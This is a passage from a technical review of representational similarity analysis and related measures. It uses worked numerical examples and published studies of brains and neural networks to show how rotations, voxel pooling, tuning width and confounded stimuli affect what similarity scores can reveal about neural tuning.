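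The invented table from the first section shows how this can happen. Imagine a second population in which neurons A and B mix the responses of neurons 1 and 2, and neuron C copies neuron 3:

A = (neuron 1 + neuron 2) / √2

B = (neuron 1 − neuron 2) / √2 + 2.83

This turns the axes of neurons 1 and 2 by 45 degrees and reverses one of them. The reversal is a reflection, but "rotation" here covers both. Adding 2.83 keeps B's firing rate from going below zero and shifts all the patterns by the same amount.

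| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 0 |
| Face 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0 |
| House | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | 4 |

In the new population, face 2 and the house differ by 1.41 in neuron A and 4.24 in neuron B, so their squared distance is 2 + 18 = 20, as before. The other five distances are also unchanged, so the two populations have identical RDMs.

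Their neurons respond quite differently, however. Neuron 1 responds only to faces, whereas A also responds to the house and B to the car. Although the rotation broadens the code, it also makes a single neuron enough to identify each face. Only face 2 raises A above 3.5 and only face 1 raises B above 5, whereas identifying either face in the original population takes neurons 1 and 2 together. RSA cannot detect this change from a population code to a single-neuron code for the two faces.

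Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen add that a distance can come from a large difference in a few neurons or small differences in many. A squared distance of 16 could mean that one neuron's response differs by 4 or that sixteen neurons' responses each differ by 1. An experimenter who records one cell at a time would easily notice the difference of 4 but might miss the differences of 1.

### Which populations share a geometry

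The inner product of two patterns is the sum, over all neurons, of one response multiplied by the other. Two sets of patterns have equal inner products exactly when a rotation turns one set into the other, and equal distances exactly when a rotation and a shift together do so. If one population has fewer neurons, adding silent neurons to it makes the two populations the same size.

A rotation preserves inner products because it changes neither the lengths of patterns nor the angles between them. Conversely, if the patterns in two populations have the same inner products, a rotation maps one set onto the other. Any weighted sum of the patterns in one population has the same length as the sum with the same weights in the other, because that length depends only on the weights and the inner products. Matching every sum with its counterpart therefore preserves all lengths, and only a rotation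 can do that while leaving the origin in place.

The rule for distances follows if one pattern, **o**, serves as the origin. For any two other patterns **x** and **y**,

(**x** − **o**) · (**y** − **o**) = (|**x** − **o**|² + |**y** − **o**|² − |**x** − **y**|²) / 2

With face 1 as the origin, the inner product of face 2 and the house is (4 + 32 − 20)/2 = 8 in both populations. The distances therefore determine the inner products measured from face 1, and the first rule applies to those. A shift is still possible because the distances do not determine which point in the space corresponds to no neuron firing.

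Some rotations only exchange tuning curves between neurons, but most produce new kinds of tuning. Populations with different numbers of neurons can also have the same geometry. Suppose each neuron's firing rate follows one cycle of a sine wave as an edge turns through 180 degrees. The responses of two such neurons with peaks 45 degrees apart trace a circle in the response space. Eight neurons with evenly spaced peaks, each with half the amplitude, trace a circle of the same size.

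Real data can leave a similar ambiguity. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* compared models of the fusiform face area in ten people who viewed 12 computer-generated faces. In one model, units had ramp-shaped tuning like that of the axis code, and in another, each unit preferred a particular face. The models are not exact rotations of each other, but they predicted the distances about equally well. The area's average activity was stronger for more distinctive faces, as the ramp model predicted, whereas the model with preferred faces predicted weaker activity. However, a model made of simple edge filters also matched both the distances and the average activity, so the result does not establish ramp tuning.

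### Tuning width

Changing the width of tuning curves usually changes the distances. Suppose six neurons prefer edges at 0, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees. With narrow tuning, each neuron fires 4 spikes to its preferred orientation and none to the others. With wide tuning, it also fires 2 spikes to the orientations 30 degrees away on either side.

| Difference between two edges | Squared distance, narrow tuning | Squared distance, wide tuning |
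|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 32 | 16 |
| 60 degrees | 32 | 40 |
| 90 degrees | 32 | 48 |

Narrow tuning makes all the orientations equally distinct, which Kriegeskorte and Wei call a "splitter" code. Wide tuning produces a "lumper" code, which brings similar orientations together and moves dissimilar ones apart. The patterns for the wide code lie close to a circle, and two dimensions account for 90% of their variance, compared with 40% for the narrow code.

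### Fisher information

An RDM covers every pair of stimuli in an experiment, whereas Fisher information measures how sensitive a population is to a very small change in one stimulus. If neuron *i* has the tuning curve *f*ᵢ(*θ*), where *θ* might be the tilt of an edge, and each neuron has independent normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, the Fisher information is

*J*(*θ*) = Σ *f*ᵢ′(*θ*)²

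where *f*ᵢ′ is the slope of the curve. A neuron contributes most where its curve is steep and nothing at its peak. If two neurons' responses change by 0.3 and 0.4 spikes per degree, *J* is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Its square root, 0.5, is how far the response pattern moves per degree, so tilting the edge by two degrees moves the pattern by one standard deviation of the noise. The smallest tilt that an observer can reliably detect is therefore at best proportional to 1/√*J*.

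Doubling the width of every tuning curve doubles the number of neurons that respond to a given edge, but halves their slopes. Each neuron's squared slope is then a quarter as large, so the sum of squared slopes across the population falls by half. For a variable with two dimensions, such as position on a screen, doubling the width quadruples the number of responding neurons, so the sum stays the same.

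Fisher information reflects only the distances between neighbouring stimuli. For 30 stimuli along a line, these are 29 of the 435 distances in the RDM. Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate what this leaves out with two simulated neurons whose response patterns lie along a curve of fixed length. Bending the curve into a hairpin preserves the distances between neighbouring stimuli, so Fisher information does not change. But stimuli on opposite arms become easy to confuse, and the total information the responses carry about the stimulus falls.

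An RDM of separate photographs cannot show how responses would change if one photograph were altered slightly. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) therefore compares networks by their Fisher information for a chosen kind of small change, averaged over many images. To test the measure, the paper used it to match corresponding layers of independently trained networks. It found the right layer up to 93.8% of the time, about the same as the 94.4% for linear CKA, which compares response patterns. The paper also found differences between networks with standard training and networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. The geometry determines Fisher information only if the experiment samples stimuli finely enough.

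### Readout and noise

A linear readout can undo a rotation by changing its weights, and a shift by changing its threshold. In the original population, a threshold of 2 on neuron 1 separates the faces from the other two images. In the rotated population, A and B add up to 8.49 for either face and 2.83 for the house or the car, so a threshold of 5.66 on the sum works equally well. If the noise in each neuron is independent with a variance of 1, both readouts are right 97.7% of the time. The same argument applies to non-linear decoders that can first rotate the patterns.

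However, the readout has to receive signals from all the relevant neurons. A later neuron connected only to B, with a threshold halfway between B's responses to face 2 and the car, would classify each of those two images correctly only 76% of the time.

The argument also requires that the rotation leave the noise unchanged. This holds for independent noise of equal size in every neuron, because it forms a round cloud around each response pattern. If the noise is normally distributed but unequal or correlated, the Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Poisson noise is harder to deal with because it grows with the firing rate.

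The squared distance between face 1 and face 2 is 4 in both populations, so with equal noise the best readout identifies the face correctly 84% of the time in either. The accuracies differ if the neurons instead have independent Poisson noise. In the original population, only neuron 2 distinguishes the faces. It never fires for face 1 and fires twice on average for face 2, so a readout that reports face 2 whenever neuron 2 fires is right 93% of the time. In the rotated population, both faces make A and B fire at fairly high and therefore noisy rates, and the best readout is right only about 69% of the time.

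Researchers often take the square root of each firing rate before calculating distances, which makes the size of Poisson noise roughly independent of the rate. The squared distance between the two faces then becomes 2 in the original population and 0.24 in the rotated one, so RSA can distinguish the two populations. The correction is approximate, especially at low rates, and Kriegeskorte and Wei consider it an open question how best to handle such noise.

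### From neurons to voxels

A voxel's signal is a weighted sum of many neurons' responses, so voxels also re-describe the patterns along new axes. Suppose that the neurons are randomly intermixed and each voxel gives each neuron a random weight with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². If *d*ᵢ is the difference between two stimuli in neuron *i*, the expected squared difference in a voxel is

*σ*² Σ *d*ᵢ² + *μ*² (Σ *d*ᵢ)²

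The first term is the true squared distance multiplied by a constant. If positive and negative weights balance, *μ* is 0 and the second term disappears. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma then guarantees that a modest number of such measurements approximately preserves all the distances. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of stimuli and does not depend on the number of neurons.

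But more neural activity generally means a stronger voxel signal, so the weights are mostly positive, and the second term exaggerates differences in total activity. With weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, *μ*² is three times *σ*². In the original table, the squared distance between the two faces becomes 4 + 3 × 4 = 16, in units of *σ*². The squared distance from face 1 to the house stays at 32, because those images produce the same total activity. The face–house squared distance is therefore only twice the face–face one in the voxels, down from eight times in the neurons. Subtracting each pattern's average across voxels removes the extra term in this idealised case.

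Clustering causes a different problem. Neighbouring V1 neurons respond to the same part of an image but prefer different orientations. Suppose that one voxel sums the responses of two neurons for the left side of an image, one preferring vertical bars and the other horizontal bars, and a second voxel does the same for the right side. One image has a vertical bar on each side, and another has a horizontal bar on each side. If each bar adds 1 to the response of the neuron that prefers it and does not affect the others, the squared distance between the images is 4 in the neurons but 0 in the voxels. For two images that each contain a single vertical bar, one on the left and the other on the right, the squared distance is 2 in both.

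*Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* describes a set of eight such images for which the voxel distances should correlate negatively with the neural ones. This is a worst case, but the researchers also found distortions with photographs. They treated five layers of AlexNet as brain areas, simulated voxels that averaged nearby units, and used RSA to infer which layer had produced each set of data. The wrong layer scored highest for two of the five. Changing the amount of averaging often altered the RDM more than switching layers did. When they also simulated the averaging in their predictions, without knowing its exact range, they identified all five layers correctly.

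Pooling can also make an area seem more invariant than its neurons are. In the study of the fusiform face area, the edge-filter model had no built-in tolerance for changes in viewpoint. But mirror-image views of a face activate mirror-image sets of filters, and pooling these made the model's responses to the two views almost the same. This pooling greatly improved the model's match with the area. Similar voxel patterns for two views therefore do not show that the neurons respond similarly to both.

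### Encoding models and RSA

An encoding model predicts the response of each neuron or voxel from a weighted sum of features, so it seems to test tuning more directly than RSA does. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, in *Representational models*, show that the two methods usually test the same property. If **U** is a table of responses with a row for each stimulus and a column for each of *P* units, its second-moment matrix is

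**G** = **UU**ᵀ / *P*

Each entry in **G** is the inner product of two response patterns, divided by the number of units. The squared distance between the patterns for stimuli *i* and *k*, also divided by the number of units, is *G*ᵢᵢ − 2*G*ᵢₖ + *G*ₖₖ. RSA therefore tests **G** through these distances, which preserve everything in **G** except the position of the origin.

An encoding model sets **U** = **MW**, where **M** contains each feature's value for each stimulus and **W** contains the weights for each unit. Researchers usually penalise large weights to avoid fitting noise. This amounts to assuming that the weights come from a normal distribution, and if their covariance is **Ω**, the model predicts

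**G** = **MΩM**ᵀ

A third method, pattern-component modelling, treats each unit's tuning as a random draw from a normal distribution with second-moment matrix **G**. It calculates how probable the data are under that distribution, without fitting weights for individual units.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte compared the methods on simulated data from three experiments, two on finger movements and one on 96 images. Pattern-component modelling identified the correct model most often, as expected, because the data met its assumptions exactly. It was only 1.5 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best version of RSA and 0.9 to 2 points more accurate than regularised encoding models. Encoding models without regularisation did worse. Once they had nearly as many features as there were stimuli, they could fit any data, and their accuracy in identifying the correct model fell to chance.

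The success of an encoding model therefore doesn't show that the brain uses that model's particular features. If we leave out the shift of 2.83 and give each model's features independent weights of equal variance, a model with neurons 1, 2 and 3 as its features predicts the same **G** as one with A, B and C. The two models would fit any recording equally well but produce different maps of which features drive which parts of the brain, so researchers need a reason other than fit to prefer one map.

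The fitted weights describe the tuning of each recorded unit, which RSA discards, but comparing models by their overall fit makes little use of this information. Tests that go beyond the second moment could use it. In the example, again without the shift, the squares of the responses add up to 68 in both populations, but the fourth powers of the responses add up to 1,040 in the original population and 840 in the rotated one. Higher powers give more weight to strong responses, so they are sensitive to how far a code concentrates its activity in a few strong responses.

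### What distances can reveal about the dispute

RSA connects the two views because any hypothesis about single neurons predicts a geometry that researchers can test on a population. Suppose that every neuron responds to only one of the images in an experiment. The squared distance between two images is then the sum of a contribution from each image's neurons, so for any four images split into two pairs, the squared distances within the pairs must add up to the same total however the images are paired. In the example, pairing the faces with each other and the house with the car gives 4 + 32 = 36, but pairing face 1 with the house and face 2 with the car gives 32 + 36 = 68. At least one neuron must therefore respond to more than one image, as neurons 1 and 2 do.

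For those 92 images, the clusters of animate and inanimate objects in monkey IT similarly show that the population cannot consist only of such exclusive neurons, though it could include a few among many broadly tuned ones.

Neurons that each respond to more than one image can also produce a geometry that passes the test, so passing it is not evidence for exclusive neurons. If four neurons each fire 4 spikes to a different one of four images and none to the rest, every pair of images is at a squared distance of 32. Three neurons produce the same distances if each fires 4 spikes to image 1, 4 spikes to one other image that is different for each neuron, and none to the rest.

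RSA does not address the dispute over how many neurons it takes to identify an object, because it treats all rotations of a population's responses as equivalent, even though they may differ in that number. This difference does not affect the performance of a decoder that receives signals from every neuron, with equal and independent noise. To find out whether it matters in a brain, researchers need evidence that would change under rotation, such as whether the same tunings recur across individuals.

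## Whether single-neuron tuning matters beyond the geometry

Kriegeskorte and Wei's rotation argument does not settle whether real brains with the same geometry differ in their tuning. If only the geometry matters, two monkeys' individual neurons should match no better than after a random rotation of one monkey's responses. If they do match better, some tunings recur from brain to brain, and the axes are privileged. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, call the first possibility the arbitrary basis hypothesis and the second the convergent basis hypothesis. Distinguishing them requires a measure that changes under rotation.

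### What each measure ignores

Every similarity measure is unaffected by some differences between populations. The mildest such difference is the order of the units, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Renumbering is a special kind of rotation, and a rotation is a special kind of linear map, which can replace each unit with any weighted sum of the units. A measure that is unaffected by linear maps is therefore also unaffected by rotation and renumbering.

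To define these measures, put the two populations' responses in tables **X** and **Y**, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. Subtract each unit's average, then scale each table so that its squared entries add up to 1. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best possible rotation:

*d* = min ‖**X** − **YQ**‖

where **Q** can be any rotation and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Allowing **Q** only to renumber the units gives the one-to-one matching distance, which does change under rotation.

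Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no fitted rotation:

CKA = ‖**X**ᵀ**Y**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ · ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖)

The matrix **X**ᵀ**Y** contains the inner product of every unit in one population with every unit in the other. A rotation changes these entries but not the sum of their squares. Linear prediction, which fits a weighted sum of one population's units to each unit in the other, is unaffected by any invertible linear map. So is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of the two populations that correlate most highly.

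The table compares the original invented population with three altered versions of itself.

| Change | Average correlation between matched neurons | Linear CKA | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber the neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate them into A, B and C | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply neuron 1's responses by ten | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |

Only the matched correlations detect the rotation. The stronger responses of neuron 1 change the distances between the patterns a great deal, but the matched correlations do not detect this change because a correlation ignores the size of a unit's responses. The one-to-one matching distance would detect both changes.

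Like CKA and the Procrustes distance, RSA is unaffected by rotation if it uses Euclidean distances. Rotation can change the correlation distance, which subtracts each pattern's average across neurons, because that average depends on the axes. For example, the correlation distance between face 1 and the house is 1.5 in the original population and 1 in the rotated one.

### Soft matching

One-to-one matching requires two populations of the same size. Khosla and Williams removed this restriction with the soft matching distance:

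*d* = √(min Σ *P*ᵢⱼ ‖**x**ᵢ − **y**ⱼ‖²)

where **x**ᵢ is the list of unit *i*'s responses in one population, **y**ⱼ is the list of unit *j*'s responses in the other, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the match between them. The strengths can't be negative. They must add up to 1/*N*ₓ for each of the *N*ₓ units in the first population and to 1/*N*ᵧ for each of the *N*ᵧ units in the second.

The soft matching distance compares two populations by solving a transport problem. Each population has a total weight of 1, split equally among its units, and all the weight in the first must be moved to the second. Moving a given weight incurs a larger penalty between units with more different tuning. The distance is the square root of the smallest possible total penalty. If the first population has two units and the second has three, each unit in the first sends 1/2 and each unit in the second receives 1/3.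 In the best plan, each sender fills one receiver and sends its remaining 1/6 to the third. When the populations have equal numbers of units, the best plan pairs the units one to one.

A simpler method would match each unit to its best partner and let several units share a partner, but this favours large populations. Suppose populations X and Y each have three units, no unit in X correlates with any unit in Y, and a third population contains copies of all six. The simpler method would match X and Y perfectly to the large population, although X and Y have nothing in common. Soft matching gives each a correlation score of 0.5 with the large population, because half of the large population's units have no counterpart in the smaller one.

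In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) extended the method to match whole networks, so that a layer in one network can correspond to several layers in another. For two Llama language models of different sizes, the average correlation between the original responses and those reconstructed from the other model was 0.56. The correlation was 0.51 when each layer was matched to its own best partner, and also 0.51 when the researchers shuffled which layers went together. A fairly high matching score is therefore weak evidence that two particular layers correspond.

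### Rotation tests in networks and brains

Khosla and Williams tested for privileged axes in networks that classify small photographs. They rotated one network's responses by increasing amounts, up to a fully random rotation, and calculated the soft matching score with a second network at each step. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers. It also fell when the networks had different architectures or had learned from different sets of photographs, and only the tuning of the units can explain these falls.

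In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) applied such tests to several kinds of recordings from different brain systems. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that the brain's axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than other axes would.

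In functional MRI, each axis is the response of a voxel rather than a neuron. If neurons with different tuning were thoroughly intermixed, a voxel would average them in nearly arbitrary proportions. Voxel axes that are consistent across people therefore suggest that neurons with similar tuning cluster together within each person's brain, as face-selective neurons do in face patches. This consistency doesn't show that each neuron in one brain has a counterpart in another.

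The effect can also be very small. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the running list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token, treating each position in the list as a unit. They compared one reference model with 12 others on 627 sentences, using some sentences to find each unit's best match and others to calculate the correlation. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. Rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 pairs, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but more than 90% of the match did not depend on the axes.

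Rotating the models also lowered their correlation with voxels in the language areas of people who had read the same sentences, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. A rotation fitted to improve the match did better than the original axes for every model, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes only "partially canonical". They note that the original axes come much closer to the best possible rotation in sensory brain areas and in image networks. The evidence that tuning matters is therefore stronger for vision than for language.

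Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about image networks. They paired the units of networks trained from different random starting weights. The correlation between paired units stayed almost constant as the networks got wider, up to 32 times the original width, whereas it should have risen towards 1 if wide networks converged on one set of tunings. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

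This does not contradict the rotation tests, because Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, not with rotated copies of the trained networks. Two networks can match poorly and still match better than they would after a rotation. De Varda and colleagues measured this advantage during training, using pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. It averaged 0.003 before training, not significantly different from 0, and 0.014 at the end. Training can thus favour some axes without giving every network the same ones.

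### Why networks might share axes

A second experiment by Brown and colleagues shows that axes matter within a single network. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the inputs to one layer's non-linear function, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. Retraining could not restore the lost accuracy, whereas in a purely linear network the next layer could have reversed the rotation. When they repeated the procedure through successive layers, accuracy fell about as far as if those layers had learned nothing.

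Networks probably share axes because the non-linear function acts on each unit separately. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared axes also improve performance. They trained 180 networks to classify photographs while rewarding either a high or a low soft matching score with one layer of a reference network. For every layer, the networks with high scores were more accurate, and the gap widened in deeper layers. However, soft matching also depends on the geometry, so the networks with low scores may have learned worse geometries as well as different axes. A stricter test would hold the distances fixed and change only the axes.

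Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved in *Contravariance Theory* that non-linear functions can force two networks to share axes. The main case is rectified units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative inputs into 0. Suppose network A has two such units with inputs *z*₁ and *z*₂, while network B's two units receive *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂. Each network's inputs are a linear map of the other's, consisting of a rotation and a change of scale. The table shows what happens after rectification.

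| *z*₁, *z*₂ | Outputs of network A | Inputs to network B | Outputs of network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |

No function can recover A's outputs from B's, because B gives the same output in the last two rows and A doesn't. A linear map can't produce B's outputs from A's. A's outputs in the first and last rows sum to (1, 1), and so do those in the middle two rows. A linear map would keep these two sums equal, but B's outputs sum to (2, 0) for one pair of rows and (0, 2) for the other.

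The general reason is that a rectified unit's output has a kink where its input is 0. For unit 1 in network A, the kink lies along the line *z*₁ = 0. In network B, the kinks lie along *z*₁ + *z*₂ = 0 and *z*₁ − *z*₂ = 0. Adding and rescaling B's outputs can make these kinks stronger or weaker, but can't move them to *z*₁ = 0. If the next layers of the two networks also agree up to a linear map, their kinks must lie in the same places, so their units must have the same tuning apart from a scale factor.

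The theorem applies only to units that the network uses. A used unit receives inputs on both sides of 0, and the next layer gives its output a weight other than 0. If the inputs to two adjacent layers agree exactly up to a linear map, every used unit in one network has its own counterpart in the other. A hard task guarantees that many units are used:

share of units with a counterpart ≥ *m*/*d*

where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can do the task well enough. If a layer has 500 units and the task requires at least 300, at least 60% of the units must match.

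Yamins and Nayebi also proved that agreement at the last layer alone can force the earlier layers to match, one at a time from last to first. This result needs a stronger condition, minimality, which rules out redundant units in each layer. It holds for all but a vanishingly small share of possible networks, although training might tend to produce the exceptions.

Neither result covers the running list in a language model, because no non-linear function acts on its entries one at a time. De Varda and colleagues nevertheless found weakly privileged axes in it. They suggest that some of the list's tuning may come from the units that write to it, possibly because the usual training algorithm adjusts each weight separately.

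The theorem does not guarantee that two networks have the same geometry. Suppose a second population contains neurons 1 and 2 from the example and four copies of neuron 3. It has the same tunings as the original, but the squared distance between face 1 and the car rises from 32 to 80, while that between face 1 and the house stays at 32.

### Whether brains meet the theorem's conditions

No two brains agree exactly up to a linear map, so the version of the theorem that allows errors is the relevant one. It lowers the guaranteed share:

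share of units with a close counterpart ≥ *m*/*d* − *e*²/(*κ*²*d*)

where *e* combines the errors of the linear maps at the two layers, and *κ* is a constant that depends on the set of networks and on how close a match the researcher demands. In the example with 500 units, if *κ* were 0.1, an error of 1 would lower the guarantee from 60% to 40%, and an error of 2 would remove it altogether. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constant for real networks, so nobody can yet say whether the errors between two brains are small enough for the theorem to guarantee anything.

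Minimality is doubtful in brains. The theorem allows exact copies of a unit, but neurons' tuning is more often similar than identical. One animal's V1 neurons might prefer edges at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and another's 5, 15 and 25 degrees. Both sets could serve vision equally well, although no neuron in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Redundancy also protects a brain against the loss of cells. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimality because it saves energy. They also argue that artificial networks probably use many of their units, since larger ones keep performing better, but a larger network can benefit from extra units without needing all of them.

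The condition about hard tasks is easier to accept, since animals constantly recognise objects from different angles and in different light. An experiment with a few dozen isolated pictures is far less demanding, which is why Yamins and Nayebi recommend complex tasks with natural stimuli. A small set of images also makes the theorem's premise impossible to check. With 92 images and 674 neurons, as in the monkey recordings that Kriegeskorte and colleagues used, a linear map could match almost any two sets of responses exactly.

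Biological neurons also differ from rectified units. Yamins and Nayebi's proofs cover a smooth version of rectification, which may be closer to how a neuron's average firing rate depends on its input. But the brain has feedback connections, and the preferred axes of some face cells reverse about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, so these cells have no single axis to match over their whole response. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to expect shared axes in artificial networks, but only a hypothesis about why they might exist in the brain.

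### How superposition lowers matching scores

Two networks can represent the same features and still have units that match poorly, if superposition distributes the features over their units in different ways. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers the score. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In one network, a unit responds to feature *f*₁ alone. In the other, a unit mixes *n* features equally:

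*u* = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ) / √*n*

Dividing by √*n* gives the mixed unit a variance of 1 as well. The two units share only *f*₁, so their correlation is 1/√*n*, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. If a unit in one network combines features 1 and 2 and a unit in the other combines features 2 and 3, their correlation is 0.5.

To see whether this happens in practice, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to represent 64 features, each present 10% of the time, with only 8, 16 or 32 units. For the features that both networks represented, almost every unit's best match had a correlation below 0.5. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the autoencoders' features instead of the units. The soft matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units, and came close to 1 with 32. It fell for those with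 8 units, perhaps because the two networks in each pair represented different features.

The autoencoders raised the score in a deep layer of two standard image networks, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. In an intermediate layer, they raised it for the transformer but lowered it for ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers contain less superposition, so the autoencoder's errors may outweigh its benefits there.

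The autoencoder features also predicted the responses of voxels in the higher visual areas of four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For one representative person, the predictions were 13.9% better than those from the original units for ResNet50 and 3.5% better for the transformer. The other three showed similar patterns.

The improvement in predicting voxels is not straightforward evidence of superposition. Describing the same units along different axes would not improve linear prediction, but a sparse autoencoder's features depend non-linearly on the units, so they may supply information that a weighted sum of the units could not. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have created new representations instead of recovering existing features.

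A low matching score therefore does not show that two networks represent different things, but superposition by itself does not explain the results of the rotation tests either. If each network distributed its features over its units entirely arbitrarily, a further random rotation should not change the score on average. The score falls, which suggests that networks are somewhat alike in which features they combine. Longon and colleagues point out that networks could even converge on the same mixtures, so a privileged axis need not correspond to a single interpretable feature.

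### Which measures recover known groups

If tuning distinguishes one kind of system from another, a measure that is sensitive to tuning might be better at grouping similar systems. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested this with 35 image networks, which they divided into families by architecture and training method. They scored each measure by

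*d*′ = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √((*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²) / 2)

where *μ*₁ and *σ*₁² are the mean and variance of the similarities within families, and *μ*₂ and *σ*₂² are those between families. A higher score means that the measure separates the families more clearly.

| Measure | *d*′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |
| CCA, two versions | 1.55 and 1.02 |

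Among the methods that fit one network to another, those that allow fewer changes were better at recognising the network families. Soft matching scored higher than Procrustes, which scored higher than linear prediction. But RSA and CKA scored slightly higher than soft matching, although they largely ignore the neuron axes, so a measure does not have to be sensitive to tuning to recognise these families. A high score also does not show that a measure captures the differences that matter most for recognising objects, because it reflects only agreement with the families that the researchers chose.

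Wu and colleagues repeated the test with ten visual areas in four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, asking whether each area resembled the same area in other people more than it resembled different areas. Measures sensitive to geometry or tuning again did better than linear prediction. Combining the measures produced much higher scores, 12.42 for the networks and 21.45 for the brain areas. However, the method for combining them strengthens links between systems with similar neighbours, which can tighten the groups by itself, so the higher scores are only partly due to different measures contributing different information.

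## Why similarity scores can mislead in both directions

Researchers can be wrong to infer, as they often do, that two systems represent objects in the same way because their RSA score is high, or in different ways because it is low. This is true even when the measurements are free of the noise biases described earlier. Two systems can have similar distances between their responses to images even if they respond to quite different properties of those images, and the distances can differ between two codes that work equally well.

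### Different features, similar distances

Suppose one system responds only to an object's shape and another only to its shininess. Light bulbs and glossy balloons are alike in both respects, and a dog differs from them in both. If all the objects in an experiment follow this pattern, the two systems will have similar RDMs although they have no feature in common. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect. It requires that categories far apart in shape also be far apart in shininess, which is a stronger condition than each category having its own typical shininess.

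The simplest simulation by Dujmović and colleagues describes each object by two numbers, which place it as a point on a plane. It compares two systems. The first bases the similarity of two objects only on the distance between their points, and the second only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin. One set of objects forms clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are 9.9 units and about 76 degrees apart. Both systems separate these clusters, and their similarity tables correlate highly. Another set forms clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so only the first system separates them. The correlation is then low, although neither system has changed. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the image set a modulation effect.

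They then produced both effects in networks that classify photographs into ten categories. One network learned from ordinary photographs. Others learned from copies with one added pixel whose position revealed the category. In one version, they placed the ten pixels so that the distances between them matched the first network's distances between categories, with a rank correlation above 0.9. In two other versions, the pixel distances were unrelated to the first network's distances or ran in the opposite order.

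The networks trained with the pixel classified the photographs perfectly when the pixel was present and at close to chance when it was missing, so they relied on it entirely. Yet when the test images contained the pixel, the network with matched positions had almost as high a similarity score with the ordinary network as a second ordinary network would. The other two networks scored much lower.

The same approach worked with brain recordings. The added clue was a small white patch for the monkey data of Majaj and colleagues, and again one pixel for the human data on the 92 images. This time the networks that relied on the clue had not been trained on photographs beforehand, so earlier training could not explain a match.

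| Brain data | Position of the clue | RSA score with IT |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey IT, 8 categories | Matched to the distances in IT | As high as an ordinary network's |
| Monkey IT, 8 categories | Unrelated to those distances, or reversed | Lower |
| Human IT, 6 categories | Follows the hierarchy of categories | As high as an ordinary network's |
| Human IT, 6 categories | Random | Lower |

The human result is more worrying because the researchers did not fit the pixel positions to the brain data. They put the pixels for animate things near one another and away from those for inanimate things, and grouped faces and bodies in a similar way. Real features such as colour and texture may well follow the same hierarchy, since cats are more like dogs than like ships in many respects.

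But the monkeys and people had looked at the original images, without any added patch or pixel. The experiments therefore show that a score cannot identify the feature behind it, but not that ordinary networks match IT because of a confound. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found a confound in the existing image sets. A clue that is the same for every image in a category cannot explain a match within that category, such as the match between monkey and human distances for images of bodies, although different finer features could still produce similar distances there.

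Inferring shared features from a high score assumes that no other features would have produced the same distances for those images. Researchers can test this assumption with new images in which the candidate features no longer occur together, such as shiny dogs and matt light bulbs. If the score drops sharply, the original match depended on the choice of images. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend "controversial stimuli", designed so that rival models make contrasting predictions.

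### Making shape and category independent

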